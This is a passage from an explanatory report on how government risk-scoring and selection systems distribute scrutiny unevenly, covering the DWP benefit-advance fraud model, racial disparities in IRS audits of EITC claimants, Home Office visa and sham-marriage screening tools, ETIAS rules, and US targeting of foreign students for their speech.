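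In the published figures, the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Human review barely changed this gap, leaving non-UK nationals 2.20 times as likely to be flagged and then refused. Review narrowed the gap for applicants aged 55 to 65 from 2.80 to 1.62, but widened it for those aged 16 to 24 from 1.67 to 2.02. The remaining gaps may reflect real differences in fraud, or staff may have judged some groups more harshly. It is impossible to tell which from these figures, because DWP uses the staff's decisions to measure whether the model was right.

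Human review also comes too late to prevent the check. Legitimate requests that the model flagged had a median delay of one day, while requests that no fraud control had stopped were paid the same day. This is a modest burden for most people, but the applicants had asked for money urgently, and the median does not show how long the longest waits were.

### The case for secrecy

DWP withheld 17 fields of the model's entry in the register, arguing that publishing too much would help fraudsters. It used a Freedom of Information Act exemption for information that could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. That risk is a good reason to hide the model's features and threshold, which a fraudster could use to write a request that passes.

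The risk of helping fraudsters is a much weaker reason to hide results by group. In 2025 DWP published the kind of figures it had blacked out a year earlier, including one showing that the model flags people who report an illness only 37% as often as others. A fraudster could exploit this by inventing an illness. If DWP considers that figure safe to publish, publishing the total number of flags can hardly be more dangerous.

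Nobody outside DWP can easily challenge these decisions. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people can complain about a refused freedom of information request and have the law enforced, but cannot do the same about gaps in the register. The register is also incomplete. By February 2026 only 11 of its entries mentioned fraud, according to the committee's findings reported in Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud 'underdeveloped', say MPs*.

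Confidential inspection is an alternative to publication. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, asked DWP whether the model used nationality or ethnic origin. DWP showed IMA staff classified material during a visit, and IMA (2026) reported being satisfied that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". This is useful independent evidence about the model's inputs, but it does not explain why non-UK nationals were flagged more than twice as often, which could happen through proxies for nationality.

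### Two statements about AI and fraud

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. DWP replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the figures and did not mention the advances model, for which it had already published results by age.

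Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. DWP said staff would make all the decisions.

Both statements can be true, because the October reply was narrower than the question. Spencer had asked about "investigation", and DWP answered about "fraud investigation". Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether someone receives the right amount, and may uncover an underpayment as well as fraud. The word "directly" excludes any system in which an employee looks at the case before an investigator does. An advance request is also separate from the claim, so the reply may not cover the advances model. DWP may also not count a test as use, or may have started the test after it replied.

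DWP has answered like this before. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, it said that "algorithmic fraud detection tool" was "not a term we use" and that the advances model was its only machine-learning model "deployed at scale". The phrase "deployed at scale" leaves out trials. National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted four more models in development and testing, and Big Brother Watch obtained internal analyses that found disparities in pilot models too. DWP's replies make scrutiny depend on an MP guessing the terms it uses, though they don't prove that it meant to conceal anything. A better question would cover any software that helps choose people for any kind of check, including software on trial.

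The distinction between a review and an investigation matters less to the person selected, because a review can also do serious harm. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that DWP repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Nothing indicates that an AI model selected her. The review programme is also far larger than the checks on advances. About 6,000 staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*.

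### Figures that would settle the question

DWP could show whether its checks are uneven by publishing five counts for each group and each model, including models on trial:

- requests or claims that the model scored
- those it flagged
- flagged cases in which staff found something wrong
- random checks that staff carried out
- random checks in which they found something wrong

Suppose the model scored 100,000 requests from non-UK nationals and flagged 4,000, of which staff refused 600. Staff also checked 2,000 requests chosen at random and refused 40. The flag rate is 4%, the hit rate 15% and the estimated base rate 2%. About 98,000 requests were legitimate and the model flagged 3,400 of them, a false positive rate of 3.5%. Anyone could repeat the calculation for UK nationals and compare the results.

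The random sample does not need to be large for this purpose. With 2,000 checks, the true base rate could plausibly be between 1.4% and 2.6%, but the false positive rate would stay close to 3.5% across that range. A larger sample would be needed to tell whether one group's higher flag rate matches a higher rate of fraud. Schofield wrote that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances, so its existing control group may be too small.

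DWP already checks a sample of Universal Credit claims every year to estimate fraud and error, which led to overpayments of 8.5% of spending on the benefit in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Breaking that sample down by group would give approximate base rates for Targeted Case Reviews. All these figures still depend on staff judging cases fairly. DWP could test this by having a second employee decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the applicant's name, age or nationality.

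## Tax audits of low-income workers in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, pays benefits as well as collecting taxes, and it audits many of the low-paid workers who claim them. The IRS also audits thousands of randomly chosen tax returns every year, whereas DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries into benefit advances. Researchers have used the random audits to investigate why the agency's other audits fall unevenly.

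*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for the 2014 tax year. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so its selection software could not have used it.

### The credit and its audits

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supplements the earnings of workers on low and moderate incomes. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax a worker owes, the IRS pays out the difference. For 2014 the maximum ranged from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. About 19% of taxpayers claimed it, and they received $2,122 on average.

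The rules on children are complicated. The claimant must be related to the child in one of several listed ways and live with the child for more than half the year. A man who lives with a woman but is not married to her cannot claim for her child from an earlier relationship, even if he helps support the child.

A program called the Dependent Database selects about three-quarters of the claimants whom the IRS audits. It compares returns with other records, such as birth certificates and custody decisions, and applies rules and risk scores. No employee reviews its selections. The IRS conducts 94% of claimants' audits by mail, and in about two-thirds of all claimants' audits it withholds the refund until the audit ends. If the claimant does not reply in time, the IRS generally rejects the claim.

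### How researchers obtained the data

Tax returns are private and the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so for many years outsiders had only indirect evidence of bias. In 2021 the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that five southern states had a disproportionate share of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) audits, according to its 2025 report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*.

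That year President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* describes how Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford University team, which could analyse anonymised returns. The study covered 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 ordinary audits, plus nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. It was not entirely independent of the IRS, because its authors included IRS and Treasury staff, and IRS policy prevented them from publishing details of how the agency selects returns.

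### Estimating race from names and addresses

The Dutch auditors of DUO could link students to official records of origin, but legal and institutional constraints prevented the American team from doing the same with census records. Instead, they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from three pieces of information: first name (F), surname (S) and neighbourhood (G). The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

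Pr(Black | F, S, G) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

Here p₁ = Pr(F | Black) × Pr(S | Black) × Pr(G | Black) × Pr(Black), and p₀ is the same product for people who are not Black. The first-name frequencies for each group come from mortgage applications, and those for surnames and neighbourhoods come from census data.

Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the odds that a given taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. Suppose also that the taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname is three times as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's neighbourhood. The odds rise by a factor of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, to 288 to 88, or a probability of 77%.

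The multiplication assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not quite true. To check the estimates, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters state their race. The estimated probabilities were fairly accurate on average, but poor at classifying individuals. Treating everyone with a probability above 50% as Black would have missed 32% of Black taxpayers and misclassified 9% of other taxpayers.

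### Why the result is a range

The researchers therefore kept the probabilities and used them in two ways. An example with 2,000 taxpayers shows why the two methods give different answers. Each person in Group A has a 20% probability of being Black, and each person in Group B has an 80% probability. The researchers can see only these probabilities and the last row of the table.

| | Group A | Group B |
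|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 200 | 800 |
| Audits of Black taxpayers | 4 (2%) | 24 (3%) |
| Other taxpayers | 800 | 200 |
| Audits of other taxpayers | 8 (1%) | 4 (2%) |
| All audits | 12 (1.2%) | 28 (2.8%) |

The true audit rates are 28 in 1,000 for Black taxpayers and 12 in 1,000 for others, a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

One method divides each audit between Black taxpayers and everyone else according to the probabilities. It assigns Black taxpayers 20% of Group A's 12 audits and 80% of Group B's 28, a total of 24.8, and assigns the other 15.2 to everyone else. The resulting estimate of the gap, 0.96 percentage points, is too low because the auditors chose Black taxpayers at a higher rate than others within each group.

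The other method draws a straight line through the two groups' audit rates and extends it to people who are certainly Black or certainly not. The rate rises by 1.6 points as the probability of being Black rises from 20% to 80%, so it would rise by 2.67 points from 0% to 100%. This estimate is too high because people in Group B are audited more often than people of the same race in Group A, and the method also attributes that difference to race.

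In general, let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audited a person, B whether the person is Black, and b the estimated probability. With enough data and accurate probabilities, the two estimates approach:

lower estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

upper estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The true gap in audit rates lies between the lower and upper estimates if both covariances are positive. This requires that Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and that taxpayers with a higher estimated probability are audited more often than others of the same race. The North Carolina data supported both conditions for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. The data did not confirm the second condition for people who did not claim the credit, so the true gap for that group may exceed the upper estimate.

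For all taxpayers, the estimates were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. Better information about race narrows the range. When the team used only addresses, much as PwC did in its study of DUO, the range widened to 0.70–1.74 points.

### Where the gap arises

The table shows the audit rates from the two methods.

| | Black taxpayers | Other taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 1.24–1.71% | 0.36–0.43% |
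| EITC claimants | 2.99–3.73% | 0.85–1.04% |
| Everyone else | 0.40–0.47% | 0.29–0.30% |

The IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others partly because they claim the earned income tax credit more often, and it audits claimants of any race more than four times as often as people who don't claim the credit. But it also audits Black claimants about three to four times as often as other claimants. According to The Washington Times (2023), Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and received 43% of the audits.

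In the team's preferred calculation, different audit rates among claimants account for 70–73% of the overall gap, and the higher rate of claiming accounts for 20–21%. The rest arises among people who do not claim the credit. These shares depend on the method, and the share from different audit rates among claimants ranges from 32% to 83%.

The lower estimates show why the shares vary so much. About 32% of Black taxpayers and 17% of others claimed the credit. If the IRS had audited Black claimants at the same 1.04% rate as other claimants, the overall gap of 0.81 percentage points would have shrunk by 0.63 points, or 78%. If Black taxpayers had instead claimed the credit at the same rate as others, with audit rates unchanged, the gap would have shrunk by 0.39 points, or 48%. The two reductions add up to more than 100% because each change would reduce the effect of the other.

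The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependants. In this group, the audit rate for Black men was more than four percentage points higher than for other men.

### What the random audits made possible

A higher audit rate for Black claimants could be justified if they underpaid their taxes by more than other claimants did. Random audits can show whether they did, unlike ordinary audits, for which the IRS chose whom to check.

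Under its National Research Program, the IRS examines a random sample of about 14,000 returns a year, almost line by line. It samples some kinds of returns at higher rates than others, so researchers weight the results to represent all taxpayers.

Combining the results of the random and ordinary audits shows how likely people who underpaid by a similar amount are to be audited. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, and 20% of those it audits underpaid by about $5,000. If the random audits show that 10% of the whole group underpaid by that much, those people's chance of an audit is 3% × 20% / 10% = 6%. Elzayn and colleagues did this calculation for Black and other claimants at each level of underpayment. Black claimants tended to have underpaid more, but at every level they were more likely to be audited than other claimants.

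This is selective enforcement by the IRS's own standard. Its officials told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of non-compliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographics.

### Credits or total tax

The disparity depended heavily on whether the agency was looking for overclaimed credits or for unpaid tax of any kind. Suppose one claimant wrongly claims three children and receives $5,000 too much in credits. Another hides most of the income from a business and underpays by $20,000, including $3,000 in credits that someone with that income should not have received. An agency looking for overclaimed credits will audit the first claimant before the second, while an agency looking for any unpaid tax will audit the second before the first.

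Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who are not eligible for credits. To test the effect of this objective, Elzayn and colleagues used randomly audited EITC claimants, whose correct tax was known, as a stand-in for the full population of claimants. They trained one model to predict overclaimed credits in dollars and another to predict total underpaid tax, using largely the same information that the IRS has. They trained each model on four-fifths of the returns and used it to rank the remaining fifth, repeating the process until every return was ranked.

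They then simulated auditing the top 1.45% of each ranking, the actual audit rate for claimants. They also ranked claimants by what the random audits had found, to see what would happen if the predictions were perfect.

| Audits chosen by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Underpaid tax found per year | Cost in examiners' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
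| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

Selecting audits by predicted credit overclaims produced nearly the same disparity as the real selection, in which the lower estimates of the audit rate were 2.99% for Black claimants and 1.04% for other claimants. Selecting audits by predicted total underpayment found almost 80% more unpaid tax and reversed the disparity, making other claimants nearly four times as likely as Black claimants to be audited.

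The reversal occurs because the groups tend to make different mistakes. By the lower estimates, 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependant, compared with 16% of others. Lower marriage rates among Black claimants probably contribute to this gap, because the rules fit unmarried families poorly. The largest underpayments came mostly from hidden business income, and those who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

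The important choice is whether to focus on credits or total tax, but early accounts of the study emphasised the choice between looking for any underreporting and looking for large amounts. SIEPR's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, a Stanford article about the January 2023 version, quotes one of the researchers on that difference. The 2024 version reports evidence that predicting the likelihood of an overclaimed credit rather than its size does not drive the disparity.

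Choosing audits by total underpayment would also treat the two groups unequally. Even with perfect information about who owes the most, other claimants would face about 2.2 times as many audits as Black claimants, and the predictive model increases this to 3.8 times. The model for credits also made the disparity larger than it would be with perfect information, but in the opposite direction, with more audits of Black claimants.

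### Missing fathers in the records

Prediction errors are a second source of the racial gap in audit rates. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits and by how much, it would still have audited Black claimants more often, but the gap would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96.

Some of the excess probably comes from incomplete birth records. The father's details were missing for 54% of the children whom Black claimants listed, compared with 37% for other claimants, while mothers' details were missing at about the same rate in both groups. Missing fathers' details make it harder for the software to confirm that a man is claiming his own child. This fits with the especially wide gap among unmarried men, although IRS secrecy prevented the researchers from showing how much weight the software gave these records.

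Changing a model's inputs may also reduce the disparity, even without more accurate data. After the team removed six inputs that were distributed very unevenly by race, its model of credit overclaims performed about as well and the disparity fell substantially.

### The case for checking credits

The IRS has practical reasons to concentrate its audits on credit claims. Examiners' pay comes to about $23 for an audit of a claimant without substantial business income and about $370 for a claimant with it. In credit audits, the IRS usually asks for documents that people can mail, and it can withhold a refund more easily than it can recover money already paid.

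These savings matter on a fixed budget. In the simulation, choosing audits by predicted credit overclaims found about $177 of underpaid tax for each dollar of examiners' pay, compared with $31 when choosing them by predicted total underpayment. With only $13 million to spend, the IRS could carry out just a tenth as many audits if it targeted total underpayment, and it might find less tax overall. The case for targeting total underpayment is stronger if the agency can expand its budget, because spending an extra $121 million would find another $1.8 billion, or about $15 for each additional dollar. But the IRS would not collect all of that money, and the cost figures exclude appeals and debt collection.

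The agency could reduce the disparity without switching to more expensive audits. Elzayn and colleagues tested choosing audits by total underpayment while keeping the existing proportion of audits of people with substantial business income. This still produced a smaller disparity than the existing system.

Audits by mail also shift much of the work to taxpayers, who spend an average of 30 hours on each one, according to estimates the study cites. Some people never reply, which saves the agency work but does not prove that their claims were wrong. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, so these audits may reject more of their valid claims.

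Political pressure is another reason. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement in a deal with House Republicans that preserved funding for the credit. Federal law also requires agencies to measure improper payments, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud and are estimated at around 25% of EITC spending. In practice, this requires the IRS to conduct a minimum number of random audits of claimants. But the law does not set a number of ordinary audits, and Congress has not required the agency to prioritize credits over other unpaid tax.

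The racial disparity therefore appears to be accidental, but it followed from a deliberate choice of priorities.

### Changes since 2023

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the disparity in May 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the IRS regularly reviewed its selection system but did not consider unintended bias in the data and assumptions, according to Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias*.

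The division responsible for most EITC audits then cut the number it started by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024. Fewer claimants faced an audit, but the cut would not by itself make the selection fairer. If the IRS had reduced audits of Black claimants and other claimants by the same proportion, Black claimants would still be about three times as likely as the others to be audited.

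The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so the total barely changed. Almost all the audits the division planned for 2024 were of people with incomes below $400,000, so the change mainly moved audits from one group of low- and middle-income taxpayers to another.

The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records. Information on mothers improved considerably, but information on fathers remained incomplete, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers. The agency was testing whether healthcare tax forms could supply some of what was missing, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024).

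It also planned two pilots. One would use machine learning to replace the existing rules for checking eligibility. The other began in August 2024 and uses postal audits to check business expenses on returns that claim credits. This second pilot directly tests the study's proposal, because cheap audits of business expenses would weaken the main financial argument for concentrating on children.

In May 2025, TIGTA reported that the IRS had no measurable goals for reducing the disparity, and warned that without them the agency could not judge whether its changes had worked. The IRS had done a preliminary analysis of the new scoring model by race, but thought it too early to publish findings before most of the audits had closed. It planned to estimate race from names and addresses, as Elzayn and colleagues had done, and compare the results with the earlier disparities. It also agreed to monitor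 the demographics of its audit selection every year.

### The position in 2026

The IRS has since lost thousands of auditors and other staff, CBS News reports in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $6.5 billion in 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*.

It is unclear whether the cuts moved audits towards or away from low earners. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reports that the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals overall and 27% fewer of those with incomes above $400,000, which would mean a slightly larger fall for everyone else. But by the rounded counts in the same article, audits fell by about 26% above that income and 20% below it.

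*IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) reported that audits still fell mainly on people with the highest and lowest incomes, while middle earners were the least likely to be audited. According to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026), the share of refundable credits that the IRS paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. With fewer staff and more improper payments, the IRS has a stronger incentive to rely on the cheap mail audits where most of the racial disparity arose.

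## Visa and border screening

Immigration rules treat people differently by nationality, whereas tax, benefit and student-grant rules formally apply to everyone in the same way. A state can require visas from the citizens of one country but not another, and it can check applicants more closely if they come from countries whose citizens often overstay. An outsider who finds a gap in treatment between nationalities therefore has to work out how much of it the law allows.

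### The British visa streaming tool

From at least 2015, Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, used software called the streaming tool to sort visa applications into green, yellow and red. Campaigners quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* compared the colours to a fast lane, a slow lane and "a full digital pat-down". Officials still decided each case, but according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, an account by the challengers' barristers, the tool gave applicants with "suspect" nationalities a higher risk score. Officials then treated their applications more sceptically, took longer over them and were much more likely to refuse them.

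Every applicant got a decision, but officials examined some files more closely than others. The campaigners argued that this could reinforce itself, as patrols can in predictive policing. Suppose two countries each send 1,000 equally good applications, and officials refuse 15% from the country rated red and 5% from the country rated green. The records will then contain 150 refusals for the red country and 50 for the green one, and a rating that draws on past refusals will make the red country look three times as risky. Nobody can correct the record later, because people who were refused visas cannot show that they would have gone home on time.

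In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, asked the High Court to find the tool unlawful. They argued that it was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law. Government lawyers replied on 3 August that the Home Office would stop using it pending a redesign, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The decision took effect on 7 August. The Home Office did not accept the allegations. In Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020), it said it had been reviewing the tool and would make its processes "even more streamlined and secure".

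The Home Office suspended the tool without a court decision (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*), so it never had to defend the tool at a hearing. The list of suspect nationalities, the weight the tool gave them and the refusal rates for each colour all stayed secret. The campaigners had stopped the tool but lost their best chance of finding out what it had done, and applicants already refused a visa could not tell whether a red rating was the reason.

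### The sham marriage model

The Home Office has also used an automated system since March 2015 to look for sham marriages, in which a couple marries only to get round immigration controls. Registrars pass on details of planned marriages, and the system rates each couple green or red, where red means that officials should investigate. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) reported that in April 2019 the Home Office introduced a machine-learning version developed from three years of past referrals. Over 12 months in 2019 and 2020, according to *The Home Office Laboratory*, the Home Office received 16,600 notifications of marriages involving a non-European national and investigated 1,299 of them, or about 8%.

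Public Law Project's *Written evidence (NTL0046)* explains that couples under investigation must provide more information, often have to attend an interview and accept home visits, and cannot marry if they refuse.

The Public Law Project, the charity that later obtained DWP's fairness analysis, used a freedom of information request to get the Home Office's equality assessment of the model. The assessment contained an incompletely labelled graph of how often couples failed the screening. Joseph Tomlinson, a law professor, read these approximate figures from the graph.

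| Nationality of one partner | Couples rated red | Marriages screened |
|---|---|---|
| Albanian, Romanian | 20–25% | Over 1,250 |
| Bulgarian, Greek | 20–25% | Under 500 |
| Pakistani | 15% | Over 1,250 |
| Indian | 10% | Over 1,250 |

Chance cannot explain the gap between Albanians and Indians. With 1,250 marriages in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than three percentage points, and the actual difference is at least ten. Tomlinson also compared the results with each nationality's share of migrants in Britain, but this adds little because a nationality's size doesn't affect what fraction of its marriages should look suspicious.

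The Home Office said that the model did not use nationality or any protected characteristic, and that its criteria occurred together more often among couples of these nationalities. It said the result recorded the nationalities involved but was not in itself indirect discrimination. Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence for the Public Law Project, disagreed because he knew of no objective justification the Home Office had offered for the disparity.

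Binns described several ways bias could have entered the system. Registrars have some discretion over which couples to refer, and the model uses their observations of the couple's behavior. A registrar who misreads the manners of one culture could therefore affect both the training data and the scores of new couples. Past investigators may also have looked harder at couples with a ten-year age gap and so found more shams among them. Even with perfect records, a model trained mainly on the majority will wrongly flag a minority's genuine marriages if a large age gap signals a sham in most couples but is ordinary in that minority.

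### The tribunal's ruling

The model has eight risk factors, and the Home Office has disclosed three: the couple's behaviour in front of the registrar, the number of journeys they have made together and the difference in their ages. The Public Law Project asked the First-tier Tribunal to order the release of the other five, without their weights. The judges refused in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner*, heard in January 2023. They accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination" but thought people could use the criteria to adapt their behaviour or answers to officials.

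The tribunal also reasoned that the charity had managed to demonstrate indirect discrimination without the criteria and could seek a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. This only partly answers the charity's case. Flag rates by nationality are enough to reveal a disparity, but whether the Home Office can justify it depends on what the model measures and whether some other factor would work as well with less harm, and nobody can argue about that without knowing the factors. The tribunal gave less weight to the charity's case because officials investigate before anyone loses the right to marry, but the investigation is itself a burden, as it is for a student visited by DUO.

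The Public Law Project then took the judges' suggestion and announced a challenge to the model itself (Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*). The Home Office declined to discuss the specifics with the BBC (BBC News' *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*). By then, according to openDemocracy, the charity had figures in which marriages involving an Albanian were almost twice as likely to be investigated as those involving a Bangladeshi, the nationality with the next highest rate. These figures do not match the earlier graph, where four nationalities had similar rates. The two sets may cover different years, or one may count red ratings and the other investigations.

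### Choosing people for immigration enforcement

Outsiders know less about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants to Home Office staff for particular decisions or enforcement action. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes how Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year requesting information about IPIC. The Home Office released nothing until the group complained to the ICO, which regulates both information requests and data protection. Even then, the Home Office withheld the specifics, arguing that migrants would use them to game the system. The ICO ruled that an exemption for immigration controls allowed this.

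The group pieced together how IPIC works from the released pages and from documents that lawyers and the Public Law Project had obtained. It then sent the same regulator a 94-page complaint alleging that IPIC and a second tool, used to review the electronic monitoring of migrants, break privacy law. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could be banned from using the tools in this way. The public evidence on IPIC covers its purpose and the data it handles, but not flag rates by nationality, so it does not show whether IPIC flags nationalities unevenly, as the marriage model does.

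### Why a gap between nationalities proves less at a border

The Equality Act counts nationality as part of race, but it has an immigration exception that lets ministers authorise officials to treat people differently by nationality. In its first request to the Home Office, the Public Law Project asked for a copy of any such authorisation for the marriage model. When one exists, an outsider who shows that officials treated two nationalities differently may have shown only that they followed instructions.

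Real differences in behaviour between groups also make selective enforcement harder to detect. Suppose 2% of visitors from one country overstay and 6% of visitors from another. An agency that checks the second group three times as often can defend this as prioritising. If it checks them twelve times as often, the overstay rates leave a factor of four unexplained. But outsiders rarely know these rates, and the agency's own figures may be unreliable if it has mostly checked one group. Binns acknowledged that the gaps in the marriage graph might partly reflect different rates of sham marriage. The graph gives neither hit rates nor results for randomly chosen couples, so readers cannot tell from it whether they do.

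An auditor can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing people of the same nationality. The law may let officials treat Albanians and Indians differently, but that would not justify treating two groups of Albanians differently because of their religion. An auditor could also give officials visa files that are identical except for their colour ratings. If officials refused more of the red files, the rating would be causing refusals. Both tests require the operator's cooperation or a court order, and many of the people affected live abroad and have little chance of getting either.

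### ETIAS and its screening rules

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply to travellers who do not need a visa, such as British and American tourists. They will fill in an online form and pay €20 for permission to visit 30 European countries. The 2018 regulation that created ETIAS sets out how the screening will work.

Software will first compare each application with police, border and migration databases and with a watchlist. It will then apply the screening rules, which flag combinations of characteristics that the authorities associate with a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. These "risk indicators" can combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. An indicator might, for example, flag men aged 18 to 30 from one city who have no secondary education. If nothing matches, the applicant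 gets permission automatically. If something does, staff at the EU border agency Frontex check that the match is genuine, and officials in one of the member states then examine the application by hand.

The regulation contains more safeguards than anything known about the British tools:

- No indicator may rest solely on sex or age, or use information revealing race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion or several other characteristics.
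- Officials must assess each person individually and may not refuse someone automatically because an indicator matched.
- A refused applicant must receive reasons and can appeal.
- Frontex must consult a board of national representatives on the indicators and review them, and an independent board advises on fundamental rights and publishes an annual report.

These rules prohibit the direct use of ethnic origin but still allow many proxies for it. Where a minority is concentrated in one city, nationality and city of residence together may identify its members fairly well. The indicators are also based partly on statistics showing which groups have unusually high rates of overstaying or refusal. Overstaying is a reasonably independent measure, since a separate system records entries and exits. Refusals, however, are the officials' own decisions, so using them could recreate the problem campaigners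 saw in the streaming tool.

Nobody can yet test how the safeguards work in practice, because ETIAS has not launched. It was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, but the EU removed that date from the official website (The Connexion, *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*). The European Commission told Which? that it had not set a new date (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*). Corry (2026) attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the new register of border crossings (*ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*). On 17 October, Rowland (2026) reported that a launch in 2026 was unlikely (*ETIAS*).

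### A register closed to the public

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats many border systems as high-risk, including AI that assesses the risk posed by someone who wants to enter or that helps officials examine visa and asylum applications. High-risk systems must go into an EU database. Anyone will be able to look up a public authority's welfare-scoring system there, but Article 49 puts systems for migration, asylum, border control and law enforcement in a secure section, where entries contain less information and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read them.

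These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this class of high-risk systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gives the EU's large migration databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply if they start operating before August 2027. Screening rules that people write by hand may not count as AI under the Act.

The closed section will give regulators a list of systems to inspect. Britain has no such list for its border tools. But the closed section will not help journalists, researchers or lawyers, who need to know that a system exists before they can ask about it. Privacy International needed a year to get partial answers about IPIC even though it knew the system's name.

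### Selecting students by viewpoint

The disparities in the marriage model may be accidental, but a court found that in 2025 the United States government deliberately singled out foreign students and academics for their opinions.

American law lets the Secretary of State have a non-citizen deported if their presence could have serious consequences for foreign policy. Lawful beliefs and statements are generally not enough, unless the Secretary personally decides that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. Before 2025 the government had used this power only a few times. A separate power lets the State Department revoke a visa at any time and contains no such protection for speech.

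In March 2025 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the arrest and attempted deportation of pro-Palestinian activists. William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, tried the case in July. In *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, Young (2025) found that the secretaries of state and homeland security had deliberately acted together to chill the free speech of the associations' non-citizen members. He considered the evidence strong enough for a higher standard of proof than civil cases normally require.

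Witnesses described the process from the first list of names to the arrests. Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at the Department of Homeland Security, testified that his office was told to look at the people named by Canary Mission, a private pro-Israel website that profiles people it accuses of anti-Israel activity. The site listed about 5,000 people, too many for a normal unit, so the office formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark trial ends with court's ruling to come*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The team wrote reports on the people it found relevant information about. Another official, Andre Watson, used these reports to write letters referring people to the State Department. There, John Armstrong, the senior consular official, either approved a visa revocation or sent a recommendation to Secretary of State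 Marco Rubio.

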